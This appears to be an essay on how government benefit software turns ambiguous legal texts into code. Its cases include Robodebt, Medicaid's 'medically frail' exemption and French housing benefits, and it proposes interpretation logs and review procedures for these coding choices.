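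Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. His annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The program counts A$1,000 as unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights when he was on benefits, and calculates a debt.

Averaging a person's annual income across fortnights takes little more than a division by 26 in code. Officials chose to treat that average as evidence of what the person had earned in a particular fortnight. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (July 2023) found that government lawyers had advised in late 2014 that this might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 nevertheless indicated that the law didn't need to change. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated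 this way was invalid. Better programmers would not have prevented this, because senior officials and ministers were the ones who needed to act on the lawyers' doubts.

People who design forms can also decide who gets a benefit, without changing the calculation. In 2005 Florida's online application had no option for a relative applying on behalf of a child, although state law allowed such claims. As Citron explains, there was no other way to apply, so caseworkers couldn't make up for the missing option. Florida settled a legal challenge by agreeing to add it. In New York, a drop-down menu for food stamps left out a category of immigrants who had suffered domestic abuse and were entitled to apply.

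Sometimes officials change a policy to suit the software before anyone encodes it. A legal-aid worker in Massachusetts described IT specialists talking officials out of benefit policies that would have been expensive to automate, and French ministries have rewritten rules that their system couldn't implement. The final text may then be clear, and a reviewer who compares it with the code will find nothing wrong.

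### Building before the definitions arrive

In July 2025, the US Congress made Medicaid coverage for many adults conditional on 80 hours a month of work, study or community service. States had to start by 1 January 2027. The law exempts "medically frail" people but leaves the Secretary of Health and Human Services to define the term. The government had until 1 June 2026 to issue detailed rules, so states spent the first eleven of their eighteen months without a final definition. Even the initial guidance came only in December 2025, according to the health advocacy group Families USA (2026).

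States had to start building anyway. KFF's *An Early Look at Policy Decisions as States Get Ready* found that most states planned to identify frail people from Medicaid claims data, and that ten had already picked the diagnosis and procedure codes. Nebraska, which began enforcing the requirement in May 2026, published a list of qualifying conditions nearly 300 pages long.

The federal definition, in CMS's *Medicaid Program Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), asks for more than a diagnosis. The person must fall into one of five categories, such as having a substance use disorder or a serious medical condition, and the condition must also significantly impair their ability to meet the work requirement. In simplified pseudocode:

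```
# What many states had planned
exempt if diagnosis_code in qualifying_codes

# The federal rule of June 2026
exempt if condition in five_categories
    and condition significantly impairs ability to comply
```

Claims data is enough to apply the first test, but it has no field for the impairment. An advocate for people with HIV said in KFF Health News' *Trump’s Medicaid Work Rules Force States To Scrap Plans and Rework Systems* (2026) that no code shows that someone is too sick to work. Axios' *New Medicaid work rules set off clash with states* (2026) quotes Oregon's health authority, which expected it might have to reprogram its system.

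Deadlines like this give vendors more influence. Because time was short, most states planned to use the vendors they already had, most often Deloitte. A contractor who has to start coding before the client has an answer will probably choose a default, which the client then has to pay to change. By June, states had committed tens of millions of dollars to contractors. CMS (2026) announced $200 million in grants and more than $600 million in promised support from vendors.

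Its rule also tells vendors to avoid unnecessary customisation. That saves money, but it can also put one company's reading of an open term into several states' systems. Of the 38 states that had hired contractors for their Medicaid systems when Citron wrote, 20 had hired EDS. The risk is plausible here but unproven, since the states in KFF's survey were choosing the codes themselves.

Colorado's dependence on its vendor is better documented. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) reports that CBMS, which is still running, would cost about $60 million to update for the 2025 law, and that the vendor's usual timetable put the state at serious risk of missing the deadlines. The vendor controlled the plan for what to build and when. Colorado has since hired its own head of product and redirected $4.5 million to pay for 14 technologists. It intends to replace the system at an estimated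 cost of $140 million to $190 million. The state's own staff will now have to answer for more of the decisions. The center's account relies on senior Colorado officials, who have some reason to blame the vendor.

The other states are still catching up. At the end of October 2026, Political Wire's *States Not Ready for Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026), quoting Politico, reported that Louisiana didn't know how to verify school enrollment and that Missouri had no automatic way to verify that a medical condition prevented someone from working. Two weeks later, CMS offered states an optional grace period. *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months* (Landi, 2026) explains that states can use it to test and improve their systems without refusing or removing anyone for noncompliance before July 2027. On 30 November, Associated Press' *Medicaid work requirements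 leave millions uncertain as states prepare for 2027 changes* (2026) described millions of people as still unsure when the rules would apply.

### When a coded reading needs public comment

When a US agency decides one person's case, that person usually has a right to notice and a hearing. The Supreme Court recognised in 1915 that an agency can't give everyone a hearing when it makes a rule for thousands of people. Congress later created a substitute called *notice and comment*, in which the agency publishes a proposed rule, considers the public's comments and explains its final version.

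An interpretation written into code affects thousands of people, as a regulation does, but each of them encounters it as a decision about their own case. Nobody outside the Colorado agencies had a chance to comment on the "beggar" question, and an applicant could object at a hearing only if she knew that the caseworker had answered it.

Even so, many coded readings probably don't need this procedure. Federal law exempts general statements of policy, rules of internal procedure and rules that only interpret existing law. An agency could say that its 30-day month only interprets a word in the statute.

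Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, proposes a test with three conditions for when government software becomes a rule. First, officials are required to use the system for decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests. Second, its design restricts the lines of reasoning that the law would otherwise let them follow. Third, that design shapes the official record that a court later reviews.

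His clearest example concerns immigration detention. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed the "release" recommendation from its risk-assessment software, and one study estimated that this halved the number of releases. In a subtler example, disability examiners at the Social Security Administration have to use a program that also generates the official explanation of each decision. If the program leaves no room for a permissible argument, a judge sees a record without that argument and can't tell that the software excluded it.

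Mara's case could pass this test. Suppose officials have to use the program, can't enter a calendar month, and send her a letter stating only that she hasn't been out of work for a month. A court reading the file would not know that anyone had chosen between two kinds of month. Talbert is a data scientist proposing how to apply existing law, and no court has to adopt his test. He would also exempt small changes that don't materially affect results, so people could still argue about what counts as material.

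Congress can waive the procedure, and it did so for the Medicaid work requirements. CMS's rule took effect on 31 July 2026, the last day for comments. But CMS still had to publish its choices, and some of its explanations are very good. For example, the statute doesn't make clear whether the requirement covers people whose renewal is already under way when it starts. CMS calls the wording ambiguous and says a state could apply the requirement either to renewals that end after the start date or only to those that begin after it. Many states take 60 to 90 days to complete a renewal, so under the first option they would have had to ask about work as early as November 2026. CMS chose the second option, and a claimant, a state or a judge can read its reasoning and disagree with it.

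### Who has the last word

A published rule can still be wrong about the statute, and courts settle disputes about what the statute means. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that judges must interpret federal statutes for themselves, even if the text is ambiguous, and may not defer to an agency's reading just because it is reasonable. If Congress has given an agency the power to define a term, judges ask whether the agency stayed within that power.

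CMS argues that the impairment test in its definition of "medically frail" is the best reading of the words, because frailty implies trouble meeting ordinary demands, and that Congress expressly let the Secretary define the term. There is also a good argument against the test. The statute's exemption includes a person "with a substance use disorder" and doesn't mention severity, whereas its category for physical and intellectual disabilities requires significant impairment. Congress evidently knew how to write such a condition when it wanted one. An article in the National Law Review suggests that the rule may exceed CMS's authority and that legal challenges are likely. If one succeeded, states that had encoded the federal definition might have to change their systems again.

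Courts have even less reason to defer to code than to a published rule, because an agency can't give itself new powers by programming them. Running the same calculation repeatedly doesn't make it a correct interpretation of the rule either. In 2006 a federal court ordered New York City agencies to fix the system with the missing menu option so that it complied with established policy.

But a court can correct only the errors that someone brings to it. Hearing officers and caseworkers can catch errors earlier, but Citron cites research showing that people tend to trust a computer's answer even when they suspect a fault. Caseworkers in Colorado, California and Texas reviewed and finalised their systems' decisions, yet vast numbers of wrong decisions still went out.

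### One central choice or thousands of private ones

Calo and Citron (2021) extend Citron's earlier argument in *The Automated Administrative State*. Agencies are usually justified on the grounds that they have expertise legislators lack and can respond flexibly to a complicated world. They argue that an agency that hands its decisions to software it doesn't understand gives up both advantages, and so weakens the case for its own authority.

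In 2016, Arkansas replaced nurses' assessments of disabled people at home with an algorithm. The algorithm reduced one amputee's care because he had no "foot problems", and some severely disabled people went hours without access to food, a toilet or medicine. Officials admitted in court that they didn't know how the system worked.

The criticism is convincing for Arkansas, but it depends more on the officials' ignorance than on automation. A team that lists the possible meanings of "month", picks one and records why has used its expertise, even if a computer then applies that meaning to a million claims. Calo and Citron would let agencies use the technology, but want them to choose tools that strengthen their expertise.

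If thousands of caseworkers each interpret "lives with" for themselves, they may also disagree, usually without anyone noticing. An agency that makes the choice centrally can test it before it affects a claimant, and can correct it for everybody at once. CMS makes a similar argument for its own thresholds. It exempts people who care for someone they neither live with nor are related to, but only if they provide at least 80 hours of care a month. It argues that without a number, states would have to make subjective judgements and would treat similar carers differently.

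Suppose 1,000 caseworkers handle 100 claims each, and one caseworker in twenty misreads "month". Those caseworkers apply the wrong test to 5,000 claims. If the same misreading is coded into a central program, all 100,000 claims get the wrong test until someone corrects the code. Centralising therefore reduces errors only if the central reading is much more likely to be right, or if the agency corrects it quickly. Colorado took about two years to correct the rule on cancer patients, and the Australian government took about four to concede that averaging was invalid.

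Making a choice centrally does not always eliminate private ones. Colorado's caseworkers still decided what to enter in the Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS), and they used fictitious data to get around its errors. Officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds.

The argument for central choices seems strongest for words like "month", where people mostly need the same answer. It is weaker for "medically frail", because the relevant facts differ so much from person to person, but an agency can still sensibly settle part of the question. For example, CMS doesn't treat people as frail because of a substance use disorder after five years of recovery, since their risk of recurrence is then about the same as the general population's.

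Who approves an interpretive choice should depend on how it could affect people and on who has the legal power to make it. The developer who first notices the choice will often be the wrong person to approve it. The division below is a proposal, and a court could overrule any approval made under it.

| Type of choice | Example | Who should approve it |
|---|---|---|
| A technical detail that can't change any result | how the program stores an address | the developer |
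| A technical default that can change a result | rounding a date, or treating missing income as zero | the official responsible for the policy, after the developer shows how the results differ |
| A reading of a word or sentence | a month as 30 days or as a calendar month | that official and an agency lawyer, who publish the reading |
| A default that comes with a vendor's product | a list of diagnosis codes built for another state | the same two people, before the agency accepts the software |
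| The options on a form | whether a grandmother can apply for her grandson | the official responsible for the policy, after caseworkers and claimants have tried the form |
| A number or proxy for an open standard | 24 hours for "reasonable notice" | whoever has the legal power to make rules, normally after public comment |
| Removing an official's discretion | cancelling every payment when the statute says "may" | the legislature, unless it has already allowed this |
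| A calculation the statute doesn't permit | spreading a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights | only the legislature, by changing the law |

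## How visible the choices are, and how they come to light

An official can approve an interpretive choice only if somebody has noticed it, and the approval does little for a claimant who never hears about it. How visible a choice is depends on four separate questions:

- Did the coder notice it?
- Did anyone write it down?
- Can overseers, such as ministries, auditors and courts, inspect it?
- Can a person it affects discover and contest it?

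A system can pass one of these and fail the next.

| Decision | Noticed? | Written down? | Open to overseers? | Open to the people affected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When a foundling becomes British (Imperial College) | yes | yes, with the reason | yes, in a published paper | nobody was affected, since this was research |
| Averaging a year's income (Robodebt) | yes, by government lawyers in 2014 | yes, in legal advice | poorly, because the proposal to Cabinet indicated that the law could stay as it was | only after years of invalid debts |
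| Cancelling every payment after "must" became "may" (Australia) | no | no | only after outside lawyers came across it while advising on something else | no, the standard letter gave no reasons |
| Which Medicaid renewals the work requirement covers (CMS) | yes | yes, with the alternative | yes | yes, in a public document |

Robodebt is the worrying row, because the lawyers noticed the problem and wrote it down, and the averaging went ahead anyway.

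Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer noticed a choice. When a program counts a month as 30 days and no note explains why, the developer may have weighed the alternative or may never have thought of it. The code records the option chosen, but not the alternative, the reason or the person who decided. Even that limited record can be lost. Merigoux (2023), in *Scoping AI & Law Projects*, recalls inspecting the rules of a major payroll-software company, which kept them in a database with no version history, only one copy for development and one for live use. If the company changed a rule in May, the database could not show which rule had produced a payslip from March.

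### Rebuilding French housing benefits

More than 5.5 million people receive French housing benefits, which cost about €18 billion a year. The rules have accumulated since 1945, and there are now six modes of calculation using four formulas. The family-benefits fund, CNAF, does most of the calculating. In *Règles, calcul et politique*, Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022) tried to compare CNAF's source code with the law but couldn't use the code. CNAF had published its main program, CRISTAL, which dates from about 1997, but the researchers judged its mixture of COBOL and material from a software-engineering tool unreadable. CNAF had not published a newer program from about 2018, written in a proprietary Oracle language.

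So they rebuilt the calculation from the law. They collected 106 pages of statutes and regulations and wrote about 7,000 lines of code. A lawyer and a programmer worked side by side for 50 hours, and the team spent another 120 hours on legal research and other programming. The total is 220 hours, counting both members of the pair, which fits the team's estimate of one and a half to two months of one person's work. That is very little work for a benefit of this size. The code covers the law at one date, though, and somebody would have to redo part of it after each amendment.

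*Rules, Computation and Politics*, the article that came out of the project, sorts the developers' unnoticed choices into three types: imprecision, simplification and invisibilization. The October 2022 slides list three examples without assigning them to types, but each seems to fit one.

The application form's request for a date of conception is probably an example of imprecision. The date is medical information, and the researchers suspect that the programmers asked for it because it made the calculation easier. Most applicants have to guess it, and few know it to within five days, which can be enough to change when payments start. For example, if a supplement starts on the first of the month after three full months of pregnancy, a couple who enter 28 March get it from July, while a couple who enter 2 April get it from August.

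The researchers thought the form's simplified treatment of family situations could confuse applicants. Families are complicated enough that the rebuilt program, which the team published as *Implémentation de texte législatif* (2022), has a separate calculator for children who alternate between two homes. A mother whose son spends three nights a week with her and four with his father, for example, would struggle with a form that offered only "with children" and "without children".

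The most likely example of invisibilization is a borderline case between two families of benefit, the older housing allowances and a newer one from 1977, which favours the claimant and may have gone unnoticed. If a form leaves out the question that would reveal such a case, the claimant receives the ordinary amount, and neither she nor the official handling her file has any reason to think she could have claimed more.

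The researchers could find these choices because they also appeared in the forms, which anyone can see. Choices about rounding or the order of exceptions don't appear there. Rebuilding the program shows where the law calls for a choice, but not which option CRISTAL uses, unless someone can run the same cases through both programs.

A rebuild can also miss choices in its own code. Monat and colleagues found date-rounding ambiguities in this same housing-benefit program. Although a lawyer had sat next to the programmer, the two had made choices without noticing.

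The rebuild did turn up the errors in the legal texts, the misprinted €459 and the missing table. *Rules, Computation and Politics* treats such errors as an ordinary part of publishing regulations. That seems right, but it means the code may differ from the published text without any notice, because a developer who meets an obviously wrong figure can follow it, query it or quietly type the right one. If CNAF was already paying people on the basis of €59.47, somebody there had corrected the figure in the software, and the official text stayed wrong until outsiders reported the error.

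### Ministries that can't see the code

The team also wanted to know how officials write the rules. CNAF's IT department gave them few replies, but they held four interviews with ten people from the departments responsible for housing, the budget and social security. They found that state public-works engineers, rather than lawyers, write the housing-benefit regulations. These engineers work in specialised offices, well below the level at which politicians pay attention, and the researchers liken the regulations to technical standards.

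These departments supervise CNAF, but they can't access its source code and lack the expertise to inspect or replicate it. When CNAF says that its system can't implement a rule, the ministry rewrites the rule. The ministries also set improvement targets for CNAF, but Merigoux and colleagues point out that CNAF picks them.

The ten interviewees are a small sample, and all of them came from the supervising departments. CNAF's staff might describe the relationship differently. They could fairly say, for example, that rewriting a rule nobody can implement is better than leaving it in place and ignoring it. But a ministry that can't inspect the code can't tell whether a rule is impossible to implement or just expensive or inconvenient.

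The researchers' remedy was a web simulator for the ministries. It covers the edge cases, explains each step and points to the legislation behind it, so a drafter can try out a rule without asking CNAF. This would help the ministries argue with CNAF about what the law requires, but it would not show them what CRISTAL pays.

### Why publishing the code may reveal little

*Rules, Computation and Politics* describes its authors as "lacking access" to CRISTAL, even though the program's code was public. Both can be true, because people can download a program without being able to learn much from it.

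Agencies sometimes publish only part of their code. The French tax authority released sections of its income-tax program after numerous requests under a law similar to the US Freedom of Information Act. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* reported in 2020 that the authority had held back 35,000 lines of C code that drive the calculation. Outsiders therefore had most of the tax rules but couldn't use them to reproduce the official result.

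The published part is not easy to read either. This line has the structure of one of the simpler formulas in Merigoux's slides, with single letters in place of names such as `FLAG_TRTARDIF`:

```
result = positif(A) * positif(B) * X + (1 - positif(A)) * Y
```

The function `positif` gives 1 for a number above zero and 0 otherwise, so the formula has three possible results. If A is not above zero, the result is Y. If A and B are both above zero, it is X. If A is above zero but B is not, it is zero. A patient reader can work this out, but the original formula doesn't show what its names stand for, which article of the tax code is involved, or whether anyone intended the zero.

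Finding the right lines is also hard, because one article of law can correspond to several rules scattered through the program. Some choices are outside the code, in the application form, a table of diagnosis codes or a caseworkers' manual.

Code is much easier to check when the law is printed next to it. In Merigoux's Catala version of the rule on selling a main home, the test `>= 730 day` appears under the statutory words "2 years or more". A tax lawyer can see that someone has turned years into days, and can look up whether the regulations allow it. Two years that include a 29 February last 731 days, so the difference could matter to someone who sells one day before the two years are up.

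Publishing the code is still useful because other people can check a short, open program. The code behind France's public family-benefits simulator, for example, is only 365 lines of Python. But when an agency publishes a few million lines of COBOL, only overseers who can read that code can check it for interpretive choices.

### What a claimant can learn from a notice

Bradley Ledgerwood has cerebral palsy and has served as an alderman in Cash, Arkansas. His parents help him to eat, dress and change position, and the state's Medicaid programme used to pay for 56 hours of this care a week, based on a nurse's assessment. Then Arkansas replaced nurses' judgement with the algorithm. Brown, Richardson and colleagues report in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*, written for the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, that his hours fell to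 32, a cut of 43%, although his condition had not changed. The money no longer covered his mother's care, and the family began to consider a nursing home.

Ledgerwood could see the new number and knew that his health hadn't changed, so he had good reason to suspect the method. But he couldn't tell from this which of his answers had counted, or how much. Asking the agency might not have helped, since its officials didn't understand the system. His dispute with the state reached the Arkansas Supreme Court in 2017.

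Idaho told people even less. Under a system it adopted in 2011, an assessor scored each disabled person's needs on a proprietary form and typed the results into a budget tool, which calculated how much care Medicaid would pay for. Programme managers could raise the amount only if the person's "health and safety" required it, a phrase nobody had defined. The state didn't give people a copy of the form or let them see all of the results. It also had no process for checking whether the budgets met people's needs, so the agency couldn't have told them from its own records whether they did.

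A good notice doesn't have to be long. Suppose the 30-day month is the only thing standing between Mara and her payment. The agency could send her any of these letters:

| What the letter tells her | What she can do with it |
|---|---|
| She doesn't meet the conditions. | Appeal, without knowing what to argue. |
| She hasn't been out of work for a month. | Look for a mistake in her dates, and find none. |
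| She last worked on 31 January and applied on 1 March. The agency counts a month as 30 days, and only 29 had passed. | Argue that all of February is a month. |
| The same, and the Act doesn't define "month". | Make that argument knowing that the agency chose its reading. |

The second letter is accurate and gives a reason, so it would probably satisfy an auditor who checked only for a reason, but Mara would still be likely to give up. The third letter needs one more sentence, which a program can fill in from data the agency already holds. The agency can write the fourth only if its staff have noticed the choice.

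Even the fourth letter wouldn't reveal every kind of problem. A notice covers only one period, so Danielle Johnson could have received a perfect explanation of her Universal Credit for the period with two wages and still not have seen the loss.

American agencies often fall short of a much lower standard. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) cites federal figures from 2023 showing that nearly half of food-assistance denials were improper or lacked adequate notice. The figure combines the two faults, so it doesn't show how many of the people denied should have received assistance. But someone who gets an inadequate notice is in a poor position to find out whether their own denial was correct.

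France has stronger duties on paper. According to its rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits (2025), obligations from a 2016 law apply whenever a public agency uses an algorithm to make, or help make, an individual decision, even if the algorithm processes no personal data. But these duties don't guarantee that people learn much. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* describes a score that officials have used since 2010 to rank millions of benefit recipients by suspected risk of fraud. Until the journalists investigated, recipients had little insight into their scores, although a high one could lead to an inspector visiting their home and counting toothbrushes. The system predicts behaviour rather than applying an eligibility rule, but the people it selects also can't see what produced the result.

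### Ways of finding a choice

People outside a project have several ways to find the choices its coders made, and each has a different blind spot.

| Method | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the calculation from the law | places where the text needs a choice, and errors in the text | what the official program does |
| Running the same cases through two systems | differences in the results | a reading that both systems share |
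| Sampling past decisions and deciding them again | common errors, and how common they are | rare errors, and any reading the reviewers share with the program |
| Appeals | a wrong result for one person | everyone who doesn't appeal |
| Litigation | internal documents, and what officials knew | problems that affect people without lawyers |
| Ombudsman inquiries | how a failure happened across several agencies | problems nobody has complained about or disclosed |
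| Leaks and press reports | striking failures that an agency hasn't announced | dull ones, such as a rounding rule |

Merigoux (2023) notes in *Experience report* that few academic projects have tried to replicate a program that a public agency already runs, and that most encode law that no agency had automated. So the French study is almost the only good evidence of what such replication can find.

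Comparing two systems is quicker if both already exist, because a tester can start from an exception that is easy to overlook. *Catala*, which describes a second encoding of France's family benefits, mentions one such exception, that the usual income cap doesn't apply to families with a single child in the overseas territories. A tester could enter the same one-child overseas family twice, once with a low income and once with a high one. If one program pays the same amount both times and the other doesn't, someone has probably missed the exception. The comparison doesn't show which program is right, however, and the results will match if both programs leave the exception out.

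Sampling works best when errors are common. Michigan's automated system accused nearly 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, as Ho and colleagues recount, and 93% of the accusations were wrong. Someone who checked 20 at random would have expected to find about 19 wrong. The number of accusations alone might have revealed a problem, since Brown and colleagues report a fivefold increase over the previous system.

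The unlawful Australian cancellations would have been much harder to catch this way. There were fewer than 40 a month in a caseload of more than 640,000 people, so a random sample of 1,000 people in any month would most likely have included none. An auditor who sampled by type of decision and pulled 20 cancellations made under that section would have had 20 unlawful decisions to examine. The auditor would still have needed to check them against the Act, because all 20 would have appeared correct under the department's business rules.

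Appeals and lawsuits depend on people who notice that something is wrong and have the energy to pursue it. In Idaho in 2011 and 2012, Richard Eppink, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, began getting many calls from people whose benefits the state had cut and who did not know why. Any one of them might have thought the cut was a mistake in their own file. Eppink could see a pattern because so many of them called the same office, and the case grew into a class action for more than 4,000 people. The trial revealed facts that were missing from the notices. The state had built its tool on a small, unrepresentative set of data and had skipped the yearly recalibration it knew the tool needed. The judge also found a high likelihood of human error in copying the scores, and ruled the system unconstitutional.

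Brown and colleagues, who support such cases, warn that relief can be temporary and nearly always comes late. Ho and colleagues argue that benefit systems can't rely on a few plaintiffs to keep them fair, and that agencies have a legal duty to evaluate their systems themselves. Their argument is persuasive on error rates, but an evaluation finds only what it measures. An agency that is sure a month means 30 days will count Mara's refusal as correct. A lawsuit or an appeal brings in someone with a reason to argue for the other reading.

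Once someone has found an error in one place, the easiest way to find it elsewhere is to ask everyone with a similar system to look for it. Thirty states found the Medicaid renewal problem this way, within weeks of a federal letter describing it.

Escher and colleagues object that all such efforts treat the symptoms, because finding a bad translation afterwards doesn't prevent the next one. They are right about systems that nobody has built yet. But somebody still has to look for bad translations in existing software such as CRISTAL, which has been running since about 1997 and which its ministries can't simply rebuild from scratch.

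## Recording and reviewing the choices

Much of the work of investigating these systems would have been quicker if someone had recorded the choices when they were made. An *interpretation log* lists each interpretive choice, the alternatives, the reason and the person who approved it. This gives a reviewer a list of doubtful points to start from, which is easier to check than several million lines of COBOL. A log doesn't make the choices correct, and Robodebt went ahead despite written legal advice.

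### From an open question to an approved answer

The procedure below combines practices from several projects.

1. Flag every place where the text doesn't dictate the code, including dates, rounding and missing facts.
2. List the defensible readings. Two people should do this separately, then compare.
3. Run every reading on the same cases and see whose result changes.
4. Send the question, with those results, to someone who has the authority to answer it.
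5. Record the answer, the rejected readings and the reason.
6. Write tests that fail if a developer later switches to a rejected reading.
7. Publish the entry, and cite it in letters to the people it affects.
8. Reopen it when the law changes, a court rules on the point or someone reuses the code for another purpose.

Step 3 can overturn a first impression. Mara's rule requires her to have been "out of work for a month", and reading this as a full calendar month looked like the generous choice because it helped her. A second person listing the readings might add one the developer had missed, in which a month runs to the same date in the next month. The table gives the wait after a last shift on any date in 2026.

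| Reading of "a month" | Shortest wait | Longest wait | Mara on 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | fails |
| a full calendar month, from its first day to its last | 29 days | 62 days | passes |
| until the same date in the next month, or its last day if there is no such date | 28 days | 31 days | passes |

A full calendar month is better than 30 days only for people who, like Mara, worked their last shift on 31 January. The two are equal for 30 January, and the calendar month is worse for the other 363 dates. An official who had seen only Mara's file might have chosen the calendar month out of kindness.

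It helps to settle in writing how a rule will be interpreted before anyone codes it. *ARCHER* (2026), which describes software for checking building designs against regulations, uses an interpretation document to do this. One rule requires parking spaces to be at least 2.4 metres wide and 4.8 metres long. The document sets out when a space passes, fails, falls outside the rule, has faulty data or needs a manual check. A space that measures 10 metres or more in either direction gets a manual check, because the measurement is probably a mistake in the design file. Somebody chose the 10-metre limit, which isn't part of the size requirement, and a reviewer can see that without reading any code.

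Tests can also give unexpected results later. *Rules as Code, ?, Profit* (2022) lists five things to check when this happens: the test, the expectation behind it, the code, the interpretation and the legislation itself. Danielle Johnson lost her work allowance because of a fault in the legislation.

### A completed log entry

This is how the entry for "month" might look. The agency, like the rule, is invented.

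| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and status | 14, approved |
| Text | "has been out of work for a month" |
| Question | When does the month end? |
| Raised by | A tester, after the program refused someone who had not worked all February |
| Readings | A: after 30 days. B: after a full calendar month. C: on the same date in the next month. |
| Who is affected | Compared with A, B delays nearly everyone, by up to 32 days. C moves the date by two days at most. |
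| Sources checked | The Act does not define "month". There are no regulations, guidance or court decisions on the point. |
| Decision | C. If the next month has no such date, the month ends on its last day. |
| Reason | C is closest to ordinary usage. Under B, someone who stopped work on 30 June would qualify on 1 August, but someone who stopped a day later would wait until 1 September. |
| Best argument against | A is easier to explain, and treats people who stop work in February the same as everyone else. |
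| Approved by | Head of benefit policy and agency lawyer, 12 May 2026 |
| Tests | Last shift 31 January, applies 28 February: passes. Last shift 1 February, applies 1 March: passes. Last shift 15 March, applies 14 April: fails. |
| Past decisions | Staff will recheck every refusal made under reading A. |
| Published | On the agency's website. Refusal letters cite entry 14. |
| Related question | Entry 15: does one odd shift restart the month? |
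| Reopen if | The Act changes, a court interprets "month", or another benefit reuses this code |
| Owner | Head of benefit policy |

Each test gives a different result if a developer changes the value back to 30 days. A busy team will most want to skip the "best argument against" field, but a claimant's lawyer or a new head of policy would probably read it first.

When the law changes, the agency should give the old entry an end date and keep it. Suppose the legislature replaces "a month" with "six weeks" from 1 July, but only for new claims. An official who decides a June claim in July still needs entry 14. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), a study that includes Korean rules on which firms count as small or medium-sized, describes how encodings that follow only the text in force go wrong on transitional provisions like this one.

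### Reading the law before coding it

A log contains only the questions somebody noticed, so a team also needs ways to find the others. Agreeing on terms before coding made the Australian copyright encodings much more similar, but it catches differences in naming, not in understanding.

The Australian team's six-step procedure, which it calls *legal alignment*, is meant to bring the code closer to how a court would interpret the law. Coders read the provision, then the rest of the Act, including its definitions, and then consider what Parliament was trying to achieve. If the meaning is still unclear, they apply the courts' standard presumptions, for example that a statute doesn't apply retrospectively. They then return to the text and write the code, and test it against decided cases and other material that a court would accept. Simple provisions need only the first three steps before coding.

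This should catch things that a coder working from one section would never see, such as a definition forty pages away or a court judgment. It is less useful where no court has ruled. Australian federal courts can't settle such questions on request, because they hear only disputes about an actual right, duty or liability.

Coders can also disagree because they have different aims. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) describes the encoding of an Australian law that requires issuers of financial products to state which customers each product is for. The law mixes precise rules with broad principles, and a regulator's guide explains it. To resolve the difficulties of encoding it, the team distinguished computational, legal and regulatory approaches to interpretation.

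A computational reading of Mara's rule would favour 30 days, because it never needs rounding. A legal reading would be based on consistency with how other statutes use "month". A regulatory reading would be based on the purpose of the wait. If the wait is there to exclude people who are briefly between jobs, 62 days is hard to justify. Separating the three readings makes it harder for a programmer to pass off convenience as the law's plain meaning. But somebody still has to choose between them, and Burdon and colleagues acknowledge that legal coders have no agreed way of resolving ambiguities.

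Some choices affect a whole project and would never come up in a discussion of one word. Huggins, Witt and Burdon (2024), in *Digital Distortions arising when Encoding Regulation*, compare encoding to drawing a map and borrow four terms from cartography:

- *Scale* is the range of laws, guidance and institutions that the coders take into account.
- *Projection* is the conflict between a computer's logic and the way people interpret rules.
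- *Symbolisation* is the tendency of a coding language to emphasise some features of a rule over others.
- *Orientation* is the influence of the code's purpose, its users and its coders' own views.

They tried this on the ePayments Code, a voluntary Australian code for consumer payments. Their encoding worked mainly for its original purpose, informing consumers, and would have needed changes for other uses. A team could record its program's purpose and limits at the top of its log. A header such as "built to inform the public" would give some warning to a manager who wants to use the program to refuse claims. The four terms are less useful for finding a particular mistake, because they describe where distortions come from and a person still has to look for the distortions.

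All three methods come from research projects involving the Queensland University of Technology and seem to have remained research methods so far.

### Catala in France

In Catala, a lawyer and a programmer write the code together, putting each piece directly under the legal text it implements. In interviews at a large French administration, its designers learned that the specifications lawyers wrote for programmers were often ambiguous or incomplete, so programmers spent hours on the phone clarifying them. The designers don't expect lawyers to write the code themselves, but think they should be able to read it and object.

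This layout makes it easier to spot code that has no legal text above it or that no longer matches an amended article. It can't reveal an assumption that both partners share, as the date-rounding problems in the French housing-benefits code showed. It also doesn't automatically record a rejected reading or who approved the one in use. A Catala program therefore still needs a log, though the entries can sit next to the code.

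Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) reports two proofs of concept, one with the family-benefits fund CNAF and one with the national tax administration. It doesn't describe either as being in everyday use. In its handbook, the Catala team urges caution about automating anything other than taxes or social benefits.

### Wetsanalyse in the Netherlands

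The Dutch method Wetsanalyse ("law analysis") has gone further inside government. The tax authority had been using it to introduce new laws and replace old software by the time of the Belastingdienst's *Leidraad voor Wetsanalyse op maat* (2023), its guide to adapting the method. There are six main activities:

1. Define the question and collect the relevant law.
2. Mark up the text to show its legal structure.
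3. Settle the meaning of each term and rule.
4. Check the results against scenarios and worked examples.
5. Identify missing policy rules.
6. Build a model of the data, rules and processes.

In the third activity, the team gives every term a definition and a set of statements that are true or false under that definition. For "month", one statement could be "Someone who last worked on 1 February has been out of work for a month on 1 March". An official who can't read code can say whether that is right.

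Analysts often have to settle a meaning using court decisions, website text, work instructions or what experienced colleagues happen to know. In the fifth activity, they write down each resulting interpretation and send it to the officials responsible for policy, who should ideally turn it into a formal policy rule. Under the guide, a memo, an email or software code is not a sufficient legal basis. When the authority replaces an old program, it uses this activity to find "verborgen beleid" (hidden policy), the guide's term for choices that exist only in the software. The 2021 handbook *Wetsanalyse*, by Ausems, Bulles and Lokin, gives rounding rules as an example of something a program needs but a statute may not supply.

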